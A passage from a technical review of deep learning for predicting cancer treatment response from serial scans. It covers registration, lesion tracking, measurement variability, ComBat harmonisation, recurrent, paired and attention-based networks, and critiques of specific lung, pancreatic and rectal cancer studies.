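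The deformation still contains the missing information. At each point, its Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which the registration changed the local volume, here 2.9. Developers can give the network a map of these values as an extra input, or use the registration only to locate the tumour and then measure it on the original image. An extreme Jacobian value may indicate a failed registration, but a tumour that has really shrunk can produce one too.

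### Outlining a tumour from a seed point

Segmentation means marking which voxels belong to a tumour. A radiologist can draw the outline, or click on the tumour to give software a seed point. Software can use registration to find the same point on the next scan, but any registration error puts the seed in the wrong place.

Rocholl, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Prompts, Unreliable Segmentations*, tested this method on 300 CT scans from people with metastatic melanoma. Their model, ULS23, takes a box of voxels around the seed and is designed to outline a tumour at the centre of that box. If it outlines several objects, the method keeps the one nearest the centre. The method picked the wrong object or missed the tumour in 26.3% of cases on first scans, where the seed was at the tumour's true centre, and in 31.8% at follow-up.

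That comparison understates the problem because in 31% of follow-up cases the tumour had disappeared and the model correctly outlined nothing. The model made errors in 46% of the remaining cases. Rocholl and colleagues also used the tumour's true centre whenever the dataset had no registered position, which made the follow-up test easier.

Treatment changes how tumours look, so registration may not explain all of the errors. To isolate the effect of registration, the researchers moved the seed for the 30 tumours that the model had outlined best. The method picked the right tumour every time with no shift, less than half the time with a 10 mm shift, and almost never with a shift beyond 25 mm. Registration errors in the real follow-up scans exceeded 10 mm for a notable number of tumours.

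### Matching each tumour to itself

Software must also identify which outlines on two scans show the same tumour. A tumour may vanish, leaving nothing to match. Another may split, and if the software counts one of the pieces as a new tumour, the patient meets the RECIST definition of progression. Merging can hide growth. If two 20 mm tumours grow into a single 32 mm mass, the summed diameter falls by 20%, from 40 to 32 mm, but the total volume roughly doubles, from 8.4 to 17.2 cm³, assuming all three are spheres.

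*Unbalanced optimal transport for robust longitudinal lesion evolution* (Qahqaie, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents a matching method designed for these cases. It treats each tumour as a pile of material proportional to its volume, and finds the way to move the piles on the first scan onto those on the second with the lowest total penalty. The basic penalty for a match is the distance between the two tumours' centres divided by the sum of their radii. For centres 12 mm apart, the penalty is 0.8 if the radii are 10 and 5 mm, but 2.0 if both are 3 mm. Material can also appear or vanish, at a further penalty, to allow for tumours that are new or have gone. If two piles move onto one, the tumours have merged.

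In 49 test patients with melanoma in the lungs, the method found 79.5% of the true matches. Two methods based on distance alone found fewer, 71.4% and 70.2%, mainly because they mistook existing tumours for new ones. Of the new method's matches, 93.4% were correct, compared with 94.3% and 100% for the distance-based methods. Radiologists had drawn all the outlines, so the test did not include segmentation errors.

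### Brain metastases on serial MRI

*Longitudinal assessment of radiosurgery response in small brain metastases* (Bhatti, Stewart and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that combines segmentation and tracking. The team trained it on public MRI datasets and tested it on 212 patients with 508 tumours at a Toronto hospital. The patients had received radiosurgery (a focused high dose of radiation) and had up to six follow-up visits.

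One network searches the whole brain for tumours, and a second outlines each one at high resolution. If the first network does not detect a tumour that was on the previous scan, the second still examines the tumour's old position. This helps distinguish a tumour that has disappeared from one that has shrunk to a few millimetres.

The table compares the system with nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation model. The Dice score measures how well two outlines agree. It is twice their overlap divided by their combined size. For example, two outlines of 100 voxels each that share 90 voxels have a Dice score of 90%.

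| Diameter before treatment | Dice, new system | Dice, nnU-Net | Average diameter error, first scan | Correct size category at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 cm | 89.8% | 72.8% | 1.3 mm | 91.0% |
| 1–2 cm | 92.0% | 76.2% | 1.1 mm | 92.5% |
| Over 2 cm | 93.1% | 82.9% | 1.0 mm | 93.8% |

The size categories use RECIST's percentage thresholds. For an 8 mm tumour, 20% growth is 1.6 mm, not much more than the system's average error for small tumours.

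The system also assigned each tumour a final outcome, recording treatment failure if the tumour grew and then grew again by the next scan, and a radiation side effect if it grew and then stabilised or shrank. In every size group, its judgement of whether treatment had failed matched the doctors' for about 97% of tumours, although specificity was only 83.3% for the largest tumours.

The system measures response but does not predict it, because it detects failure only after the tumour has grown, using diameter thresholds similar to the doctors'. The test excluded cystic tumours and tumours already treated with surgery or radiation. Three of the researchers have applied for a patent on this kind of system.

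### Why a change is harder to measure than a size

A measured change between two scans includes the errors of both. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard deviation of the difference is √(s₁² + s₂²). If each scan's error has a standard deviation of 10%, the difference has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14%.

The change in a tumour's size between scans is usually much smaller than the tumour, so measurement error is much larger relative to the change than to the tumour's size. Suppose a 50 mm tumour shrinks by 5 mm, and each measurement has an error of 5 mm. Each error is a tenth of the tumour's size, but the error in the difference is about 7 mm, which is larger than the change.

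Errors that affect both scans in the same way cancel out, so software that always adds 2 mm to a diameter still measures the change correctly. If two errors of 10% have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the difference is also 10%, and a stronger correlation makes it smaller. This may be why Cousin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changes in image features are more robust than single values. To get this benefit, a hospital needs to use the same scanner, settings and outlining method at every visit.

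Test-retest studies measure the error directly by scanning patients twice before the tumour has time to change. Zhao, James and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Variability in Tumor Measurements from Same-day Repeat CT Scans*, had 32 people with lung cancer get off the scanner table and lie down again for a second scan within 15 minutes. They calculated the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences between the two scans. For diameters measured by three radiologists, the narrowest range was −18% to +16% and the widest was −23% to +23%. With software, the range was −7% to +6% for diameter and −12% to +13% for volume. Because a 7% increase in a sphere's diameter is a 22% increase in its volume, the volume measurements could detect smaller changes in tumour size than the diameter measurements, despite their wider range.

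An operator helped the software by selecting each tumour on both scans side by side, and a radiologist corrected poor outlines. Both scans were taken on the same machine with the same protocol, so scans taken months apart on different machines are likely to vary more.

Some of these errors are large enough to change a patient's RECIST category. In *Variability of lung tumor measurements on repeat computed tomography scans*, Oxnard, Zhao and colleagues (2011) also scanned patients twice within minutes, and three radiologists compared the scans side by side. The differences ranged from an apparent 23% shrinkage to 31% growth, though 84% were within 10%. In 3% of measurements, the tumour appeared to have grown by at least 20%, enough to be classified as progression.

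### Texture is less repeatable than size

In *Reproducibility of radiomics for deciphering tumor phenotype with imaging*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2016) used the repeat scans from the 2009 study to test 89 radiomic features, including tumour size. They reconstructed every scan in six ways and counted a feature as reproducible if its concordance between the two scans was at least 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between 66 and 83 features met this threshold when both scans had the same reconstruction, but only 16 or 17 did when one reconstruction was sharp and the other smooth. Size measurements remained reproducible, but most texture features did not.

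Inconsistent outlining also had a large effect. One radiologist left a blood vessel out of the outline of a small tumour on the first scan, then included it on the second. Removing that tumour from the analysis raised the concordance of one texture feature from 0.28 to 0.76.

Features that are repeatable in one dataset may not be repeatable in another. According to *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics*, the public version of these lung scans contains only sharp images with 1.25 mm slices, a setting most clinical studies do not use. More features passed at that setting than at any other. *Test–Retest Data for Radiomics Feature Stability Analysis* compared the public lung scans with repeat scans of rectal cancer and found that 446 of 542 features were more repeatable in the lung data.

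Feature values can also vary with the software that calculates them. To address this, the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative standardised 169 features and showed that most were reproducible on a public dataset, according to *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*. Different programs should now get the same values of these features from the same image and outline, but differences between scanners remain. The standard also does not cover the features that a deep network learns. Developers can check those by running the network on both scans of a test-retest pair, which should give nearly the same prediction.

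### ComBat and the differences it can erase

Harmonisation tries to remove differences between scanners after the scans have been taken. The best-known method, ComBat, comes from genetics. It usually adjusts features calculated from the images, not the images themselves. For each feature, it assumes that a patient's value y is

y = α + γ + δε

where α is the feature's overall average, γ is a shift caused by the scanner, δ is the scanner's effect on the spread of values, and ε is how far the patient differs from the average. ComBat estimates γ and δ for each scanner and reverses them:

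corrected y = α + (y − α − γ) / δ

Orlhac and colleagues use simulated data to show how ComBat can convert one hospital's values to another's scale. A feature has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 at hospital A, and an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 at hospital B. A value of 16 at hospital B is one standard deviation above that hospital's average, so it becomes 8 + 3 = 11 on hospital A's scale.

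This is correct only if the two hospitals have similar patients. Suppose they have identical scanners, but A treats only early cancers, with an average of 8, and B only advanced ones, with an average of 10. ComBat would treat the difference as a scanner effect and remove it, along with any prognostic information it carried.

Developers can give ComBat information such as each patient's cancer stage so that it preserves differences related to stage. In another simulation by Orlhac and colleagues, hospital A has equal numbers of patients with early and advanced cancer, and a scan measurement averages 8 in the early cancers and 10 in the advanced ones. Hospital B has only early cancers, which average 12 because of its scanner. Without the stage, ComBat shifts B's average to 9, the average across all of A's patients. With the stage, it correctly shifts B's average to 8, matching A's early cancers.

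This works only if the hospitals recorded the relevant difference between their patients and their patient groups overlap on it. *Impact of ComBat harmonization on MRI radiomic-analysis of nasopharyngeal carcinoma* used data from two hospitals, one with a 3 tesla magnet and the other with a 1.5 tesla magnet. Any unrecorded difference between their patients would look the same as an effect of the magnets.

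The correction also depends on the tissue. When Orlhac and colleagues converted PET uptake between two hospitals, a value of 5 became 5.3 in the liver but 7.5 in breast tumours. They recommend at least 20–30 patients per scanner setting, and as many for each subgroup. A hospital with no earlier data therefore cannot use ComBat on its first patient. Those numbers may also be too small, because *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* found that ComBat could be unstable even with larger groups in a type of brain MRI.

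If a hospital replaces its scanner during a study of serial scans, most first scans may come from the old machine and most follow-up scans from the new one. ComBat could then remove the average effect of treatment as if it were a scanner effect. ComBat also assumes that measurements are independent, but two scans of the same patient are not. *Site effects how-to and when* (Bayer, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) describes a longitudinal version that accounts for repeated scans of the same person, but this version still needs some way to separate a change of scanner from the effect of treatment.

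Whether predictions improve is a better test of harmonisation than whether the averages match. In *Investigation of ComBat Harmonization on Radiomic and Deep Features*, between 27% and 77% of 172 radiomic features differed significantly between 1.5 and 3 tesla scanners, depending on the manufacturer. None did after ComBat, but this does not prove that harmonisation worked, because ComBat is designed to make the averages and spreads match, whether or not the differences were real. Orlhac and colleagues found at least 51 radiomics papers that had used ComBat, of which 41% reported better performance with it. Another 41% gave only the harmonised results, so readers could not tell whether it had helped.

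Some deep learning methods change the images themselves so that scans from different hospitals look alike. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) warns that these methods can also remove real biological differences between hospitals. But if scanner differences remain, a network may use them as a shortcut, as a later section explains. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* recommends testing a model with and without harmonisation, and again after small changes to the voxel size and tumour outlines.

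## Recurrent networks that read a series of scans

After preprocessing, a network has to combine several scans into one prediction. The most common design does this in two stages. A convolutional network turns each scan into a vector (a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers), and a recurrent network then reads the vectors in date order. *Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (Mussa, Tak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of repeated scans from all branches of medicine. About 40% of the studies used this design, though some replaced the recurrent network with a newer component. In 78% of the studies, the series had only two to four scans.

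Another 23% merged the vectors directly, for example by averaging them. Averaging is simple and suits small datasets, but it discards the order of the scans. A tumour that shrinks from 40 to 20 mm and one that grows from 20 to 40 mm both average 30 mm, but a recurrent network can give them different predictions.

### The gated recurrent unit

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the patient in a list of numbers called the hidden state, which starts at zero. It updates the hidden state with each scan's vector, using the same rule and weights each time, so one network can handle patients with two scans or eight. After the last scan, a final layer converts the hidden state into a probability.

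One widely used rule, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), comes from machine translation. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, designed it to read a phrase word by word. For scans, the equations are:

r = σ(W_r x + U_r h_old)

z = σ(W_z x + U_z h_old)

c = tanh(W x + U(r ⊙ h_old))

h_new = z ⊙ h_old + (1 − z) ⊙ c

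Here x is the vector for the current scan, h_old is the hidden state computed from the earlier scans, and each W and U is a matrix of weights learned during training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The reset gate, r, controls how much of the old state enters the candidate c, a proposed new summary. When r is near 0, the candidate depends on the current scan alone. The update gate, z, sets how much of the old state survives. When z is near 1, the unit keeps its old summary and almost ignores the candidate. (Some later papers swap z and 1 − z.)

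Suppose the hidden state is a single number, 0.6 after the first scan, and the second scan gives x = −0.8. With W and U both equal to 1 and a reset gate of 0.5, the candidate is tanh(−0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = −0.46. An update gate of 0.25 gives a new state of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.46) = −0.20, so the second scan has largely replaced the first. An update gate of 0.9 instead gives 0.49, close to the original 0.6. Because the gates depend on the scan, a network can learn to overwrite its hidden state for some scans and preserve it for others.

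Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results in preliminary translation experiments with an ordinary recurrent unit without gates. Gates help a network carry information across a long sequence, but their benefit is less clear for a sequence of three scans.

The long short-term memory unit (LSTM) dates from 1997 and inspired the GRU. It has more gates than the GRU and a separate memory cell alongside the hidden state. It also needs more weights, because it has four pairs of tables like W and U where the GRU has three. An LSTM layer that takes in 529 numbers per scan and keeps a hidden state of 256 numbers has about 800,000 weights, which is a lot to fit on a few hundred patients.

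### Skipping a missed scan

Patients sometimes miss a scheduled scan, such as the three-month scan in a study that scans them before treatment and one, three and six months after it. Software usually processes patients in batches and needs every series in a batch to have the same length, so developers fill the gap with a placeholder, often zeros, and add a mask that marks each visit as real or missing. Zhu and Chollet explain in *Understanding masking & padding*, a guide for programmers, that the mask makes the recurrent layer skip the missing steps. The unit carries its old state forward unchanged, as if z were 1.

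Without a mask, the network would process the zeros as if they were a scan. In the example above, setting x to 0 and keeping the gates at 0.5 and 0.25 would change the hidden state from 0.6 to 0.37, even though there was no scan.

This kind of mask can skip only whole visits. The standard Masking layer in Keras, for example, skips a visit only if every value in it equals the placeholder. If a patient had a CT scan but no blood test, the visit stays in the series and the network treats the placeholder as a blood test result.

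Even with masking, a network can learn from how many scans are missing, because a patient with two scans has had fewer updates to the hidden state than a patient with four. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016) deliberately uses these gaps, giving a GRU both the mask and the time since each measurement, because missing values often carry information about the outcome. This is risky in a survival study, where a scan may be missing because the patient has died, which is the immortal time problem again.

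### Starting from photographs

Because cancer studies are small, developers usually begin with a convolutional network already trained on another task, a practice called transfer learning. The standard training set is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. A network trained to classify photographs learns filters for edges and textures, some of which may also be useful on scans. Developers remove the last layer, which classifies the object in the photograph, and use the output of the layer before it as the scan's vector. They can freeze the copied weights or continue training them on scans, which is called fine-tuning.

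A CT slice has one brightness value at each point, instead of the red, green and blue values of a photograph. In *Deep Learning Predicts Lung Cancer Treatment Response from Serial Medical Imaging*, Xu, Hosny and colleagues (2019) filled the three colour channels with three slices of the tumour, 5 mm apart.

Researchers have disagreed about why this works. *Transfusion* (2019) found that copying only the scale of the pretrained weights, without the learned filters, was enough to speed up training considerably. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) concluded that transfer helps in most cases and that reusing the filters is an important part of the benefit.

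Pretraining on medical images has had mixed results. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet*, fine-tuned five types of network on three diagnostic tasks. Pretraining on ImageNet gave all five their best average scores on brain MRI and on X-rays of fractures. On chest CT, ImageNet was best for two, and RadiologyNET, a set of 1.9 million radiology images, was best for the other three. Three networks were also tested on chest CT after pretraining on RadImageNet, another radiology set, and two of them did worse than with random starting weights. All three tasks involve identifying what an image already shows, so the results provide little evidence about which features predict what a tumour will do next.

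In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) predicted two-year survival from single CT scans of lung cancer patients. The best results from networks pretrained on radiology images were about as good as the best from radiomics. With the most extreme results left out, the AUC was an average of 0.07 lower in a separate group of patients than in the original group.

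Xu and colleagues would have preferred a network pretrained on three-dimensional scans, but considered the available collections far too small. Larger collections are now available, and *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025) describes a network pretrained on 148,000 CT scans. *Longitudinal 3D Foundation Modeling for Neoadjuvant Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Tito Cruz, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2026) used a similar network, pretrained on 155,000 scans, to predict pCR from breast MRI. With the pre-treatment scan alone, its AUC was 0.56, compared with 0.64 for a network pretrained on photographs. With four scans and clinical data, its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the other network.

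The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers trained the photograph network on the pCR task but left the three-dimensional one frozen. The test set also had only 99 patients, so each AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction, and neither gap is firm evidence.

### Lung cancer, 2019

Xu and colleagues were among the first to apply the convolutional-recurrent design to cancer treatment. They studied 179 patients treated with chemotherapy and radiation for stage III lung cancer, which has spread within the chest but not to distant organs. The patients had 581 CT scans between them, taken before treatment and about one, three and six months after radiation, though not every patient had all four.

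Someone clicked on the tumour in each scan, and the software cut out a 50 mm square around that point. A ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, converted each set of three slices into a vector. A GRU then processed the vectors, using a mask to skip missed scans. Because the dataset was small, the researchers also trained on flipped, shifted, rotated and slightly deformed copies of the scans. They applied the same change to all of a patient's scans to preserve the differences between dates.

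They used 107 patients for training and tuning and kept 72 for testing. The table gives the AUC for predicting survival two years after radiation, and how much of the two years remained at the last scan.

| Scans used | AUC | Time from last scan to the two-year mark |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment only | 0.58 | Over 24 months |
| Plus 1 month | 0.64 | 23 months |
| Plus 3 months | 0.69 | 21 months |
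| Plus 6 months | 0.74 | 18 months |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra information in each scan, including the changes between scans. But each new scan is also taken closer to the outcome being predicted. A tumour that has started to grow back by six months is visible on the six-month scan, and a patient with a relapse is more likely to die in the following year and a half. The network might have done as well with the six-month scan alone. Xu and colleagues report testing only the first scan by itself, so their results don't show how much of the rise came from the series and how much from having a more recent scan.

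Missing scans may have contributed too. The mask was meant to prevent immortal time bias, but Xu and colleagues accept that some could remain.

The estimates are also imprecise. If about half of the 72 test patients had died by two years, the 95% confidence interval around 0.74 would run from roughly 0.63 to 0.85. The published p-values test whether each model does better than guessing, not whether four scans are better than three. The hazard ratio of 6.16 in the paper's abstract, which compares patients above and below a risk cut-off, has a confidence interval from 2.17 to 17.44.

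For comparison, a clinical model using stage, age, sex, smoking, general fitness, tumour grade and tumour diameter had an AUC of 0.51. This model was easy to outperform because all the patients had stage III disease, so stage could separate them only a little, and because the model included no measure of how the tumour had changed during the months of follow-up.

Xu and colleagues also tested the network against tumour change in a second group, 89 patients who had chemotherapy and radiation followed by surgery. They gave the network, which they had trained to predict one-year survival, one scan from before radiation and one from after, and checked whether its output matched what pathologists found in the removed tissue. They counted 42 patients as responders, of whom 14 had a pCR and 28 had microscopic traces of cancer. The other 47 had more cancer left.

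The network's AUC was 0.65, the same as for the change in tumour volume. Combining the two gave 0.67. The network's output and the volume change were only loosely correlated (0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation), which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the network detects something besides size. If so, it added very little here. The network required less work, since a click takes seconds and measuring volume meant outlining the whole tumour.

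The surgical patients had a different treatment from the other group, and none of them were used in training, but both groups came from the same Boston institution and were scanned with its standard protocols. Testing on the surgical patients is therefore not external validation by the usual definition, although Xu and colleagues call them an independent, external test set.

### Pancreatic cancer, 2026

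In *Deep Learning Predicts Imminent Tumor Progression in Advanced Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked whether patients on chemotherapy whose latest scan showed stable disease or a partial response would show progression on the next scan, two or three months later. This is closer to the question an oncologist faces.

The model makes a new prediction at each visit, using the scans so far. If a patient has scans at 0, 2, 4 and 6 months and the cancer progresses at month 6, the first two scans form one training example, labelled "no progression" because the month 4 scan showed none. The first three scans form another, labelled "progression". The 243 training patients provided 415 examples, of which 122 were labelled "progression". Cheng and colleagues kept all of a patient's examples in the same subset.

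Radiologists outlined the pancreatic tumour by hand on CT images from three contrast phases. The convolutional network was again a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, which the team then trained to distinguish tumour from normal tissue. It produced 512 numbers for each slice. The software averaged these across slices, giving more weight to slices with more tumour, and summed the averages from the three phases. It then appended 17 clinical values and tumour measurements and fed the resulting vectors of 529 numbers to an LSTM.

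Blood results from later visits were incomplete, so the team used only the pre-treatment results and entered zeros for every later visit. In the input data, every patient's tumour marker therefore drops to zero at the second scan. This artificial drop does limited harm because it occurs in every patient and so cannot distinguish one from another. Repeating the pre-treatment result at every visit gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.78 using zeros.

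Cheng and colleagues averaged the outputs of five versions of the model and tested the result on three groups.

| Test group | Patients | Predictions | Followed by progression | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, older records | 41 | 71 | 16 | 0.77 |
| Second hospital | 46 | 81 | 25 | 0.76 |
| Same hospital, enrolled during 2025 | 57 | 79 | 17 | 0.74 |

The small drop at the second hospital is encouraging, though both hospitals are in Guangzhou and belong to the same university. With 17 progressions, the 95% interval around the prospective AUC is roughly 0.59 to 0.89.

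At the cut-off chosen on the training patients, the model raised an alarm at 26 of the 79 visits in the 2025 group. Progression followed 11 of those alarms, and the other 15 were false. Progression also followed six of the 53 visits with no alarm. Progression at the next scan was therefore about twice as likely after an alarm (42%) as across all visits (22%), but an oncologist who changed the drug at every alarm would, more than half the time, have stopped a treatment that was still controlling the cancer.

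### Where the accuracy came from

Cheng and colleagues also added inputs to the model in steps. With the 512 image features alone, the AUC in cross-validation on the training patients (training on some of them and testing on the rest, in rotation) was 0.68. Adding the sum of the tumour diameters, the area of the tumour on its largest slice, and whether the cancer had spread, all from each visit, raised it to 0.76. Adding CA19-9, a blood marker for pancreatic cancer, raised it to 0.77, and the remaining blood results and patient details raised it to 0.78.

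In the retrospective test groups, image features alone scored 0.71 at the first hospital and 0.65 at the second. All the inputs together scored 0.75 and 0.74 in this comparison, slightly below the main reported results. The image features therefore lost the most predictive performance at the new hospital, and the ordinary measurements and clinical data compensated for the loss.

Most of the improvement over the image features came from numbers that a radiologist already records or could easily measure. An analysis of the inputs also found that the summed diameters were among the most influential at nearly every visit. Every step included the image features, so the results do not show how well a model using only the measurements and blood tests would have done. If that model had also scored 0.77, the deep network would have been unnecessary.

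The benefit of reading a series is also uncertain. Models that used a single visit had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.62, much lower than the LSTM's, but they were support vector machines and logistic regression, which are older and simpler methods. The difference may therefore reflect the type of model as well as the number of scans. Half or more of the series contained just two scans, so the LSTM had only one earlier scan to use in those cases.

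The convolutional network examined only the pancreatic tumour, yet the model predicted new tumours elsewhere (AUC 0.77) at least as well as it predicted growth in the measured tumours (0.72). The model may be detecting aggressive disease in general more than early signs of growth in a particular place.

The patients were also a selected group, because the study required at least three CT scans and no progression at the first assessment. Anyone who died or became too ill for CT after the second scan would be missing from the data, although no doctor could have known at that scan to exclude them. The model has therefore not been tested on some of the patients whose cancer progresses fastest.

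### What changed in seven years

Studies have improved in what they predict and how they test their models. Xu and colleagues predicted survival at a fixed date, regardless of what happened before then. Cheng and colleagues made predictions at visits where the cancer had not yet progressed and a doctor had to decide whether to continue treatment. They also tested the finished model at a second hospital and on newly enrolled patients, and reported what each type of input contributed. Many studies still do less, and only 24% of those that Mussa and colleagues reviewed had any external validation.

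Both studies used nearly the same network, a ResNet pretrained on photographs followed by a gated recurrent network. *Deep learning and machine learning integration of radiomics and transcriptomics*, a laryngeal cancer paper from January 2026, describes almost exactly the network that Xu and colleagues built, including the same versions of Keras and TensorFlow. The manual work increased from clicking on each tumour to fully outlining it in three contrast phases.

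The datasets in these two studies were small. *Deep learning for the prediction of early on-treatment response* (Lu, Dercle and colleagues, 2021) used a larger one, with scans from 1,028 people in a colorectal cancer drug trial. Its network had a C-index of 0.649, only slightly above the 0.627 for tumour size, so having more patients did not by itself produce a large advantage.

It is also unproven that more scans improve predictions. About half of the studies in the review by Mussa and colleagues compared a serial model with a single-scan one, and the serial model did better in every comparison. Selective publication probably explains part of this. In the breast MRI study by Tito Cruz and colleagues, adding a scan from early in treatment to the first one lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.65. The AUC rose to 0.72 with a mid-treatment scan and to 0.74 with one just before surgery, when the drug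 treatment was over and could no longer be changed.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that few effective second treatments exist for advanced pancreatic cancer, so even a correct warning may leave the oncologist with nothing better to offer.

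## Networks that compare scans, account for time gaps or predict the next scan

A recurrent network retains earlier scans only through its hidden state, so it never compares two images directly. It also treats a three-week gap and a three-month gap the same unless developers supply the scan dates. It usually learns only from patients whose outcomes are known, and most studies have a few hundred of them. Researchers have tried to get around these limits with paired networks, which compare two scans directly; time-aware attention, which weights each scan by its age; and predictive pretraining, which lets a network learn from scans of patients whose outcomes are unknown.

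### Paired networks

A paired network, usually called a Siamese network, passes two scans through the same layers with the same weights and then compares the results. For example, the edge-detecting filter from the first section, with weights −1, 0 and 1, turns a row of brightness values 10, 10, 10, 80, 80 before treatment into 0, 70, 70. After treatment, the row has faded to 10, 10, 10, 30, 30, and the same filter gives 0, 20, 20. The difference is 0, −50, −50, so the edge has weakened.

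If nothing had changed between the scans, the difference would be exactly zero. Two networks with separate weights could produce a difference even when the scans were identical. For example, if the filter for the second scan had weights of −2, 0 and 2, an unchanged row would give 0, 140, 140, and the tumour's edge would seem twice as strong.

The simplest paired networks reduce each scan to a single vector, then compare the two vectors. This loses most of the information about position, so the network may miss a tumour that shrank on one side and grew on the other. Comparing features from earlier layers keeps that information, but only if the two scans line up.

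Jin, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting treatment response from longitudinal images using multi-task deep learning*, used a network that compares scans at several of its layers to predict pCR in rectal cancer. The MRI scans were taken before chemotherapy and radiation and again in the week before surgery. A reliable prediction at that point could help a patient decide whether to have the operation.

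Software first aligned the scans from the two visits with rigid registration. The four types of MRI image from each visit then went through one of two identical three-dimensional U-Nets, which are networks designed for outlining. The U-Nets outlined the tumour, while further layers combined features from three depths of the U-Nets to calculate the probability of pCR. The team trained the network on both tasks at once, using data from 321 patients, and tested it on two other groups. The table also shows how well the stage recorded from the post-treatment MRI would have predicted pCR if "no tumour visible" were taken to mean pCR.

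| Test group | Patients with pCR | Network AUC | Network sensitivity / specificity | MRI stage sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, later patients | 44 of 160 | 0.95 | 93% / 94% | 82% / 81% |
| Second hospital | 43 of 141 | 0.92 | 91% / 92% | 98% / 81% |

These are some of the highest scores in the field, and they remained high at the second hospital, although both hospitals belong to the same university in Guangzhou. But the MRI stage also did well, with an AUC of 0.81 at the first hospital and 0.89 at the second. These AUCs are the average of sensitivity and specificity, as for any yes-or-no reading. At the second hospital, the network's AUC was only 0.03 higher.

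Jin and colleagues also trained networks on scans from a single visit, and these scored 0.14 to 0.19 below the paired network. The second scan explains only part of that gap, because the single-visit networks also did not outline the tumour. A paired network without the outlining task scored 0.07 to 0.08 below the full version, so outlining may account for about half of the difference.

The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that the network predicted pCR in about 47 patients at the second hospital, eight of whom still had cancer. One in six is too many for a test that might lead people to forgo surgery. The team reports that with a stricter cut-off and an added blood marker, only 3% of the patients selected for surveillance would have had remaining cancer. They calculated this in the group of 160, where a specificity of 99% means about one false positive among the 116 patients who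 still had cancer, so one more would have doubled the rate. They say the model is not ready for clinical use.

Paired networks are still in use for rectal cancer. *Automated deep learning model for predicting pathological complete response in rectal cancer*, from May 2026, describes one that works without tumour outlines. Its inputs are the MRI scans from before and after treatment and a third image made by subtracting one scan from the other, voxel by voxel. Subtraction makes change easy to find, but poor alignment creates false changes. If a row of voxels with values 10, 10, 10, 80, 80 shifts by one voxel between scans, it becomes 10, 10, 80, 80, 80, and the subtraction shows a change of 70 at the third voxel even though the tissue is the same.

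Mussa and colleagues found that studies with paired networks often had fewer than 1,000 participants. The design suits diseases in which patients have one scan before treatment and one after. With a longer series, developers have to choose which two scans to compare or combine the results from several pairs. The basic design also doesn't account for the time between scans.

### Time-aware attention

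Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It summarises a series as a weighted average of the scans' vectors. When the network summarises the series up to scan i, the weight on scan j is:

w_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σₘ exp(a_im)

Here m runs over all the scans up to and including scan i, and a_ij is a score. A larger score means a larger weight, and the weights add up to 1. One way to include time in the score is:

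a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + β − λ(t_i − t_j)

The network calculates the vectors q_i and k_j, each of length d, from scans i and j, and their product is large when scan j contains something relevant to scan i. In the time term, t_i and t_j are the scan dates, and λ is a positive number, learned in training, that sets how fast a scan loses influence as it ages. The learned number β raises or lowers the scores of all earlier scans together.

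*MIA-Prognosis* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early version for lung cancer called SimTA (Simple Temporal Attention). SimTA drops the q and k part, so the weights depend only on dates, and it sets a scan's score with itself to 0. Each attention matrix therefore has only two numbers to learn, which reduces the risk that the network memorises a small dataset.

For a patient with scans at months 0, 2 and 3, with λ = 0.5 per month and β = 0, the scores at month 3 are −1.5, −0.5 and 0, which give weights of 0.12, 0.33 and 0.55. If the middle scan were at month 1 instead, the weights would be 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. A recurrent network that isn't given the scan dates would process both series in the same way.

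SimTA was tested on 99 people taking a checkpoint inhibitor for advanced lung cancer, who had 793 CT scans and 1,335 blood tests between them.

Yang and colleagues used 107 radiomic features from tumours that a radiologist had outlined, rather than applying a deep network to the images. Because CT scans and blood tests fall on different dates, each type of data had its own SimTA module. The task was to predict whether a RECIST assessment would show progression, using only data from at least 90 days earlier.

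SimTA's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for an LSTM of similar size. Its handling of time probably does not explain the difference, because most of the intervals between visits varied by less than seven days, and giving the LSTM the dates or the intervals did not improve its score. SimTA may have done better because it had less to learn, or by chance, since the team tested it only by cross-validation on the same 99 patients. Its AUC fell to 0.47 without the radiomic features and to 0.58 without the blood tests. Two sources of data can predict poorly alone and well together, but results from small datasets often vary this much.

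Among the earlier scans, SimTA's time term always gives the oldest the least weight. This is a drawback for judging treatment response because the oldest is usually the pre-treatment scan, against which RECIST measures shrinkage. Stacking several SimTA modules or restoring the query and key part lets a network make more use of that scan.

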